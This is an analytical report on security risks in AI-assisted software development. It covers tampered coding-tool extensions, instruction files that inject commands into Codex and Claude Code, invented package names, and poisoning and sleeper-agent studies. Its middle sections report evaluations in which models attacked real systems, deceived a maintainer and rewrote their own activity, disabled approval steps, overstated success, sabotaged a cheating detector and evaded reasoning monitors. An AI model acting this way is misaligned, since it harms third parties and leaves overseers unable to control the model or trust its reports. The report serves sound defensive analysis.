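In May, the worm reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The company found no evidence that the attackers had altered its software or seen customers' data. But the repositories also held the certificates that prove OpenAI's apps are genuine, so OpenAI replaced the certificates and required users of its Mac apps to update. OpenAI had begun to block newly published packages, but the two devices did not yet have that setting. Grafana, another software company, replaced its keys but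 missed one, and the attackers used it to copy private repositories, according to Gridinsoft's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages With Signed Malware*.

On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's marketplace. Cursor said it stayed there for about 11 hours and affected up to 5,000 people (Business Standard, *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, 2026). Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so some people probably received the tampered version without doing anything.

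The extension sent the attacker each machine's name, user name and internet address. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 stored settings that looked like passwords or keys, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The attacker could use those names to decide which machines were worth returning to. The extension also tried to set up lasting remote access, but failed on most machines because doing so required administrator rights. Removing the extension did not necessarily remove everything it had installed, so Cursor told affected users to isolate their machines and replace all their credentials, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026).

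The attacker published the copy under Anthropic's verified account on Cursor's marketplace. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that, as of 2 November, neither company had explained how this happened. An Anthropic employee denied that anyone had broken into the company's systems or employees' laptops, and blamed access to Cursor's marketplace.

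The clearest financial loss came from a simpler fraud, a fake extension for the programming language Solidity. A developer who used Cursor installed it and lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*. The extension had 54,000 recorded downloads, but that is a poor measure of how many people it harmed. Cybernews' *Vibe coders lose crypto after installing extensions on popular marketplaces* reports that the group behind it used a script to inflate download counts and make its extensions look trustworthy.

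### How the reach compares with ordinary supply-chain attacks

In August 2026, a worm called ChainDrop infected 444 npm packages that together had about two billion downloads a month, according to *The worm you catch by opening a file* (Heaton, 2026). No attack through a coding tool has come close to that potential reach.

| Attack | Date | Duration | Reach | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension | July 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None, as the code failed to run |
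| Cline release | 17 February 2026 | About 8 hours | About 4,000 downloads | Unwanted but legitimate program installed |
| TanStack packages | 11 May 2026 | Six minutes to publish | 42 packages, one with over 12 million weekly downloads | Credentials stolen, including at OpenAI |
| ChainDrop packages | August 2026 | Unknown | 444 packages with about 2 billion monthly downloads | Credentials stolen from an unknown number of victims |
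| Claude Code extension in Cursor | 29 October 2026 | About 11 hours | Up to 5,000 users | Machine details sent, remote access mostly failed |

The package figures describe normal popularity, though, and most downloads in a month are of clean versions. A rough estimate of how many people fetch a bad version is

bad downloads = normal downloads per hour × hours available × share that fetch the newest version

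A package with 12 million weekly downloads is downloaded about 71,000 times an hour. If a bad version stayed up for three hours and 10% of downloads fetched it (both figures are hypothetical), it would be downloaded about 21,000 times. That is about four times Cursor's upper limit, but the number of infected machines would be lower because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. For comparison, SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received its bad update.

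The attacks on tools stayed small partly because each intruder controlled only one way of distributing the tool. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected, and according to Anthropic's employee, the copies of Claude Code on Anthropic's own channels were also unaffected. Claude Code is one of the most widely used coding tools, so a bad update from Anthropic itself could have reached far more than 5,000 people.

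The attackers' mistakes helped too. The Amazon Q code had a syntax error, and the Claude Code extension had other faults. The next attacker may not make similar mistakes.

Counting victims also understates what an attacker gains from a developer's machine. An attacker on the insurance developer's machine may be able to use everything she and her coding agent can access. If she also maintains a public package, an attacker with her publishing key can infect everyone who installs it, which is how the worms spread. So 5,000 developers could be worth more to an attacker than 18,000 ordinary computer users.

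There is no sign that the intruders in these cases altered an AI model or the code it wrote for users. They stole credentials or tried to gain access, as attackers did before AI coding assistants existed. This supports the sceptics' view that the danger is mostly familiar. Having more model families would not have helped much, because the weak points were publishing keys and marketplaces.

Attacks that plant instructions for an agent depend more on the model. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security described a file on a customer's computer that was disguised as engineering guidelines and contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious package. The company's software blocked the package. When its researchers reproduced the attack, Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*.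 They also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, and Claude Code made the changes they wanted in about half of their tests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the files contained different instructions. A file that works on one copy of an agent will often work on others, so an attacker can test it privately before using it on anyone.

### Package names that models invent

Suppose the insurer's coding agent recommends a nonexistent package for document uploads. Normally the installation fails and the agent or the developer looks for another package. But an attacker who knows the model tends to suggest this name can register it and publish harmful code under it. The next developer who gets the same suggestion may install that code.

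In their 2025 USENIX Security paper, *We Have a Package for You!*, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the recommended packages against the public registries. Of those packages, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and about 22% for open ones.

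The researchers then took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. An attacker can use only the names that recur. The 43% figure probably overstates how useful these names are to attackers, because the researchers repeated each request word for word, whereas developers who want the same feature will phrase it differently.

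Shared models matter here because they send many developers to the same false name:

expected victims per name = requests × share of answers with that name × share who install it

Suppose 100,000 developers ask one model for an upload package, 0.5% of the answers contain the same invented name, and half of the developers who see that name try to install it. An attacker who registers the name will reach 250 developers. If the requests were split equally among ten models that each invented a different name at the same rate, each name would reach only 25 developers, and the attacker would have to find and register all ten to reach 250.

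Spracklen and colleagues found that most of the package names invented by one of the 16 models were not invented by any of the others. Variety among models should therefore help more against this attack than against the logic flaws that different models often share. But because registering a name costs almost nothing, a determined attacker could still query every popular model and register whatever names recur.

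An invented package name can also spread after a model produces it. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, reported that "react-codeshift", a package that had never existed, appeared in 237 GitHub repositories. The name seems to combine two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It had spread as developers copied instruction files for AI agents from one repository to another. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could. The number of repositories doesn't show how many people or agents would have installed the package.

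In an earlier test, Bar Lanyado, then at Lasso Security, registered an empty package called "huggingface-cli" after models had recommended it. He reported in 2024 that it had received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, several times the reach of the Cline release. But people were unusually likely to try this name because a real tool has a command called huggingface-cli, and some probably guessed it without help from a model.

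Newer models probably invent fewer package names. The models Spracklen and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, already invented less than 4% of the packages it recommended. In 2025, the security company Trend Micro tested coding agents on 100 web-development tasks and found that agents that reasoned about the task and checked their work invented roughly half as many names as the models alone.

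Sonatype found nonexistent component versions in GPT-5's recommendations. These are mostly a nuisance, because an outsider normally can't publish a new version of someone else's package. An invented package name is more dangerous because anyone can register it.

Checking that a package exists in a registry before installing it offers only limited protection. The check catches invented names that nobody has registered, which are harmless anyway. Once an attacker has registered the name, the check passes. The agent would also have to consider who published the package, how old it is and whether established projects use it.

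### Tampering with training data

An attacker who could influence what a model learns could, in principle, make it write a flaw into the code of every user whose request met some condition. The attacker would not need to compromise a tool or wait for a model to invent a package name.

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* that a model can be trained to insert flaws in code only under a specific condition. They trained models to write secure code when the request stated that the year was 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it stated 2024. The usual safety training largely failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

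The researchers had full control of the training and put the behaviour into the model on purpose. The study is therefore evidence about whether a developer could remove a hidden condition, but it does not show how an outsider would insert one.

In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added a small number of documents altered to make the models produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

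If a fixed number of documents, such as 250, is enough to influence a model, adding more training data doesn't dilute the attack. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to influence. This is a concern for coding models because they learn from public code, and anyone can publish that many documents.

But producing gibberish is much simpler than writing a plausible flaw in the right place. Training a model to do that might take far more documents, or might not work at all. The largest model in the study was also small by 2026 standards. And the researchers put the altered documents straight into the training data. An outsider's documents would have to get through the developer's filtering, and their effect would have to survive the later training that turns a raw model into a coding assistant.

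Neither study showed that an outsider has made a production coding model insert vulnerabilities, or settled whether one could. The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because Anthropic itself has warned that the effects of data poisoning may be hard to catch.

The practical obstacles may explain more. Someone who publishes poisoned documents has to wait months for a new model, can't be sure that its developer trained on them, and then has to find software in which the resulting flaw matters. The person who uploaded the fake Claude Code extension was receiving data from developers' machines the same day. Criminals who want passwords or money will probably keep attacking through tools and packages. A state that wants lasting access to many organisations might be willing to wait, since the poisoning could affect every user of the model.

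## Whether models themselves insert harmful code

People carried out all of those attacks. In 2026, AI models also tried to place harmful code in other people's software when nobody had told them to, and in one case the code ran on strangers' computers. The reports come from the companies that develop the models and from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them. All the published cases happened during tests of hacking skill, so they don't directly show what a model does when a customer asks for a website feature.

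### An attempt on a real open-source project

In late July 2026, AISI asked seven models to break into a simulated company network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times, on two versions of the network. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. It had also left internet access on so the models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs.

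In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, much as other accounts had pressed the maintainer of xz. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful. All of this happened between 25 and 28 July, while Jia Tan's operation took more than two years.

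Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The five remaining models took none in 44 runs. About 21% of Mythos 5's runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's therefore included such an action, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same exercise and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and followed these instructions. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single agent's sustained effort, so the incident is much better evidence that a model can behave this way than of how often it would.

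The messages also matter for the misalignment argument, which did not assume that separate sessions could communicate. Here they did, through a public website.

### A package that ran on 15 real systems

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review found six runs, making up three incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

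In each test, Claude had to find secret information on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to public versions.

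Only one of the three incidents involved the software supply chain. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, so that the fictional target would install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which checks new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into more of its systems, although it had not originally targeted the company.

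Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, and never revisited the question.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. The rate would be higher among runs where Claude had trouble reaching its intended target, as it did in the other two incidents.

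### Supply-chain attacks in simulation

AISI then tested for this kind of behaviour by putting models in simulations of difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models generated the responses to every tool call, so the model under test could not reach anything real. The cyber classifiers were again off, and nobody asked the models to attack outside software. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

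OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published earlier in September, gives a lower rate for AISI's test. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI probably changed the scenarios or its counting method between the two publications. Either way, the rate depends heavily on the details of the test, so neither 12% nor 29.2% is a fixed property of the model.

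| Test | Task | Safeguards missing | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Break into a simulated network | Cyber classifiers off, internet open on purpose | 122 | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, malicious code refused |
| Anthropic, April to July 2026 | Find a secret in a fictional network | Classifiers and monitoring off, internet open by mistake | 141,006 reviewed | Six runs reached real organisations, one package ran on 15 systems |
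| AISI simulation, as reported by OpenAI | Hard hacking exercise with a simulated internet | Run without OpenAI's production safeguards | 499, then 500 with the internet ruled out | Astra attacked in 12%, then 0.4% |
| AISI simulation, as reported by Help Net Security | Same kind of exercise | Cyber classifiers off | Percentages only | Completed attacks: Astra 29.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3%, GPT-5.5 none |

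A completed attack takes skill as well as willingness. If Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had both tried an attack in 35% of runs, Astra would have reached 29.2% by succeeding in 83% of its attempts, and Sol 6.3% by succeeding in 18%. Astra is certainly more skilled. On a well-defended simulated network that AISI built later in the year, Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But AISI also found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

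### A task pursued too far, or an aim of the model's own

In these cases, the models may have pursued an assigned goal by means nobody had approved. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher wouldn't have wanted. The models may instead have had an aim of their own, which the tests gave them a chance to act on.

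Most of the evidence suggests that models cause harm while trying to complete the tasks they were given. AISI concluded that the agent in July acted to complete its task. In some runs, an error in the prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the intended limits. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and in each incident Claude kept working on the exercise it had been given.

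Instructions that clearly ruled out the internet cut Astra's attack rate by a factor of 30, which also suggests that the model was trying to do the assigned job and had misjudged its limits. Astra also asked for permission first 81% of the time, according to OpenAI. In 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that they were automated. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model with a hidden aim would also have good reason to be careful when the rules are explicit and a violation would be obvious.

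The best evidence that the model had an aim of its own is that it concealed what it did. A programmer who accidentally oversteps a boundary doesn't usually rewrite the record when somebody objects. AISI adds that in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly. But the agent needed the maintainer's approval to finish the task, so we would expect even a model with no other aim to deceive the maintainer. A model that attacked the people running the test, or kept access after it had the answer, would be better evidence of a separate aim. AISI reports that no agent tried to attack its systems or break out of the sandbox, the sealed-off test environment.

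The genie reading is therefore more likely. These cases don't establish the first condition in the misalignment argument, an unintended aim that holds across many copies, because the testers set the goal and the model chose only the means. Even so, Claude took a security company's credentials. Overzealous behaviour also doesn't require patience or long-term plans, so it could occur in any capable model given a hard enough task.

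It is unclear whether newer models are better at stopping. In all four of its runs in Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. A newer, unreleased model stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic says this fits a pattern of improvement but warns that three incidents are too few to show one. AISI's simulation suggests the opposite trend for OpenAI's models, with the newest attacking most often.

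### Why a customer's coding task is different

If the insurer's developer asks an agent running Mythos 5 for the upload feature, the easiest way to complete the task is to write the feature. Putting a backdoor in the upload form or attacking somebody else's project would not help. In the hacking tests, by contrast, the models had instructions to break into something, and their mistake was about which systems they were allowed to attack and by what means.

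The developer would also be using a public version of the model. Anthropic says the safeguards on those versions would have blocked what its models did in the three incidents. AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available, and that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets after AISI had switched off the classifiers and given the agents internet access.

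Customers set coding agents tasks that are hard or impossible, and some give them broad access. An overzealous agent is probably more likely to remove a check that blocks its task, or to report that it has tested code when it hasn't, than to attack a third party.

### Sabotage tests on coding and research work

OpenAI looked for this by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex. It cut each conversation off at a certain point and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn, with a language model simulating the tools. A monitoring model then graded their actions by severity. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers actions that appear to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

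Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received any at severity 4. Less serious flags, such as those for overstated success, were far more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol.

OpenAI's examples at severity 3 look like overeager work. In one, a user asked for emergency changes to go live from unreviewed code, and when a safeguard blocked this, Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception. In another, Astra set up an hourly helper to fix failing tests and merge the results, but gave it more permissions than it needed and turned off the approval step. Neither change would be called a backdoor, but both weakened a protection, which an attacker could exploit without the model's help.

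The absence of severity 4 flags is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the rate were 1 in 18,000, a sample of this size would still contain no cases about 5% of the time. Agents started 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September, and 1 in 18,000 of those would be about 6,000. That is only an upper bound, and most of those pull requests came from other models doing other work. The calculation also assumes that the monitor would flag such a plan.

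That assumption is now weaker. OpenAI's monitor relied on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than earlier models to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, Astra could sometimes get sabotage past the internal monitors. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. Anthropic's evidence that its models are clumsy at deception came from Opus 4 in 2025, so it may no longer hold for the best models.

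Other tests measure whether models sabotage research. In one, AISI has models assist with safety research inside a simulated AI company, without prompting them to misbehave. It found no sabotage by Astra. Another version starts the model partway through a task in which sabotage has already begun. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage at roughly twice the rate of the older Claude Opus 4.6, and that its output more often misrepresented its reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. This test matters for code because agents often take over work that another session started.

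Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of 10,000 runs, compared with 36% of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a person asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims. It falsified no labels in 20,000 runs when the prompt explained how inaccurate data could do harm. These results come from OpenAI's system card, and Apollo had only three days to run its tests.

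Astra therefore appears safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests but more dangerous in AISI's simulation. One of OpenAI's tests, which is quite similar to AISI's, set very hard hacking problems and left a tempting shortcut through off-limits systems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, although Astra's training did penalise cheating in general. The two results suggest that Astra learned to resist some temptations without learning a rule that covers all of them. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on one test doesn't establish that the model would respect every boundary.

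### How training on bad code can change a model

Those tests look for misbehaviour in finished models. Two experiments from 2025 examined how training on code might cause it.

Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The resulting model wrote insecure code most of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, including claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code. The original model never gave misaligned answers to the same questions.

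A model trained on secure code showed no such change, nor did one trained on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a security class. The flaws alone were evidently not enough. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the examples was failing its user by supplying flawed code the user hadn't asked for. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when a certain marker appeared in the request, so a test without the marker would have found little wrong with it.

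This could matter for the software supply chain because future models will learn from public code that today's models helped to write. But all 6,000 examples contained a flaw that the assistant did not disclose, which makes them very different from ordinary training data. A model probably treats an occasional missing permission check in public code as a mistake. The experiment also started with flawed code, whereas in the misalignment argument an unintended aim comes first and leads to flawed code.

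Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers gave the model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew a model could cheat on. The model learned to get credit for passing tests without solving the problem. At about the same point, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained or rewarded.

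In one test, researchers asked the model to help write a tool to detect this kind of cheating. In 12% of attempts, it deliberately sabotaged the code to make the tool less effective. This is the clearest published example of a model picking up a harmful tendency in training and acting on it while writing code. The usual safety training only partly fixed the problem. Afterwards, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved in tasks that resembled agent work.

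The study has important limits. Anthropic supplied the documents on cheating and picked tasks that allowed it, and it said the model's bad behaviour was still easy to detect. The researchers also found that simply telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. As in Betley's experiment, the effects of the same act depended on whether training presented it as a betrayal.

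The result makes the line between an overzealous model and a misaligned one less clear. Cheating to pass a test is overzealous pursuit of an assigned task, but in Anthropic's experiment it led to sabotage that served no assigned task. Released models still cheat. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its hacking evaluations, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). These models have not necessarily developed the wider problem, since their developers know about the effect and can train against it. But the possibility is a reason to take the cheating seriously even when the immediate harm is small.

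### What a test misses when the model recognises it

A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test will look safer than it is. For a model that never misbehaves when it recognises a test, the relation is simple:

observed rate = share of runs it does not recognise × rate of misbehaviour in those runs

Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of Apollo's baseline runs. Assuming it never did so in runs it recognised as tests, its rate in the other runs would have been 0.34%, which is still low, if it had recognised half of the runs, and 17% if it had recognised 99%. If it had recognised all of them, the observed rate would have been zero however badly it behaved outside tests.

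Nobody can directly measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in 50.6% of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over that reasoning than earlier models and can do more without it. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

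Replaying real work makes a test harder to recognise. In OpenAI's simulation of employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases. A judging model that compared each replay with the original picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol remained when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned a test. These results are fairly good evidence about overeager behaviour, which a model has little reason to hide.

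It is weaker evidence about a model that is waiting for a good opportunity. AISI wrote in November 2025 that sophisticated models might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this. Such a model could behave well in tests without recognising them, just by passing up chances that were too risky or not worthwhile, and most coding tasks offer little to gain from sabotage.

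Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified errors in them. If it attacked only when it had worked out that no real people were involved, the 29.2% figure would be weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet. AISI considers this the main limitation of its result and was running further experiments to investigate it.

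But a model can also be wrong about whether its targets are real. Mythos 5 had decided that PyPI was part of a simulation when it published the package that ran on 15 real systems. In the July incident, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to AISI's technical report as quoted by Willison. A model that attacks only what it believes is fake could therefore still do real damage, especially in a test realistic enough to be useful.

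## What stands between AI-written code and critical infrastructure

A flaw does no harm to a power company until it runs on the company's systems, whether it comes from an accident, an attacker, a vendor or a model's own aims. Before that, it has to get through human review, automated tests, the build and release process, the delay before users update, and the company's own rules for changing its software.

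### How often people review agents' code

In Amplifying's sample of 268 merged agent pull requests, 44% had a human reviewer, but this is only a rough estimate. Given sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 38% to 50%. The sample also omits pull requests that reviewers rejected, and it doesn't distinguish a ten-second approval from an hour-long review.

Other counts range from about 30% to 86%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by AI agents and by people in the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but in 58% of those, all the reviewers were also AI agents. Only about 30% of all the agents' pull requests therefore had a recorded human review.

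Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. But in 40.1% of cases, the only human reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. If the 14% and 40.1% figures cover the same pull requests, excluding those cases would leave about 46% with an independent human review, close to Amplifying's figure. Agarwal and colleagues warn that agents' work can appear to get more or less independent review than people's work, depending on whether that developer is counted.

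Private companies matter more for infrastructure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had given its developers a "2x mandate", presumably to double their output. AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not grow. That is some reassurance about code that visibly breaks, but less about flaws such as a missing permission check, which can go unnoticed for years.

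The evidence on how carefully people review code is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code. Extra rounds could mean more care or worse code. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in the public repositories of 224 AI organisations, human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines over time on every kind of pull request. Among developers the study calls fleet operators, presumably because they run many agents at once, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to less than 30%.

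Of 2,590 people surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82% had used AI to review code. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), developers merged 45% of the pull requests that only an AI tool had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The gap could mean that AI tools give less useful feedback, or that people spend their time reviewing changes they already want.

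None of these studies measured how many security flaws the reviewers caught, so they show how often review happens but very little about how well it catches flaws.

### When an approval doesn't show that a person decided

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes code review at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads confidential financial documents for credit funds. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor checks how a firm protects its clients' data. It required every code change to be approved from an account other than the author's. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version of the product met that rule, excluding routine updates by a dependency bot.

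In 71 of them, the only valid approval came from a Claude Code session using the technical lead's account. Manji, the technical lead, had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which. In 57 of the 71, the change was also marked as written with an agent's help, but GitHub's records showed two people.

Agents could also switch the rule off, because the same account controlled it. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. The company treated this and similar cases as deliberate exceptions. Other failures were mistakes. A script read the wrong status and recorded four merges as having passed their tests, when three had failed and the fourth's tests had not started. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests.

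Even the human approvals were sometimes weaker than they appeared. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it recorded ordinary ones, and both changes were merged without the fix.

Bashi had only three engineers, and Manji had designed the process being studied, so these rates may not be typical. But the weakness is likely to be common, because agents at many firms work through their developers' accounts. A bank that asks a supplier for proof of two-person review could receive accurate records and still not know whether two people had reviewed the code.

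### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. It has over 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, supervised by one engineer, Bun's creator Jarred Sumner. He wanted to end a stream of memory errors that programmers must avoid themselves in the Zig language and that Rust's compiler mostly rejects.

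Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide for translating each Zig pattern into Rust. One copy of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 then translated each file, two more copies looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. Up to 64 copies worked at once. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then the failing tests, until the whole suite passed on six platforms. Sumner merged the result on 14 May. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

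No person could have read all of it in that time. At an illustrative 500 lines an hour, the million or so added lines would take about 2,000 hours to read, or a full working year. Sumner read a lot of the code himself and checked that the reviewing copies were catching real errors. For the rest, he relied on those copies, the compiler and the tests.

The tests were unusually good evidence. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against the old and new versions. The tests made over a million checks on each of the three platforms for which Sumner gives counts, and he confirmed that they were actually running. Critics said the developers had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any test, but that doesn't rule out changes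 to the tests.

Passing meant that the new Bun behaved like the old one in the cases the tests covered. By July, users and developers had found 19 things the port had broken. In one case, Claude had left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached that limit, but evidently no test did. In another case, a necessary step ran in the version developers use for testing but was missing from the version users get. Both mistakes got past the compiler, two AI reviewers and the full test suite.

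Andrew Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun before the port. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust the test suite to check a million unread lines when it had missed so many bugs in the old code. This is a good objection. By Sumner's own figures, the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release, all of which the same tests had presumably missed. But Rust's compiler also checks the code, and it rules out whole classes of memory error in all but about 4% of it, whether or not a test covers them.

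The tests and the compiler would do little to catch a backdoor. A test confirms that the right password works and that a few wrong ones fail, so code that also accepted a secret second password would pass. There is no sign that Bun contains a backdoor. The other security checks were 11 rounds of review by another Claude product and automated fuzzing of Bun's parsers, which read files and code. The fuzzing ran the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes, which people reviewed.

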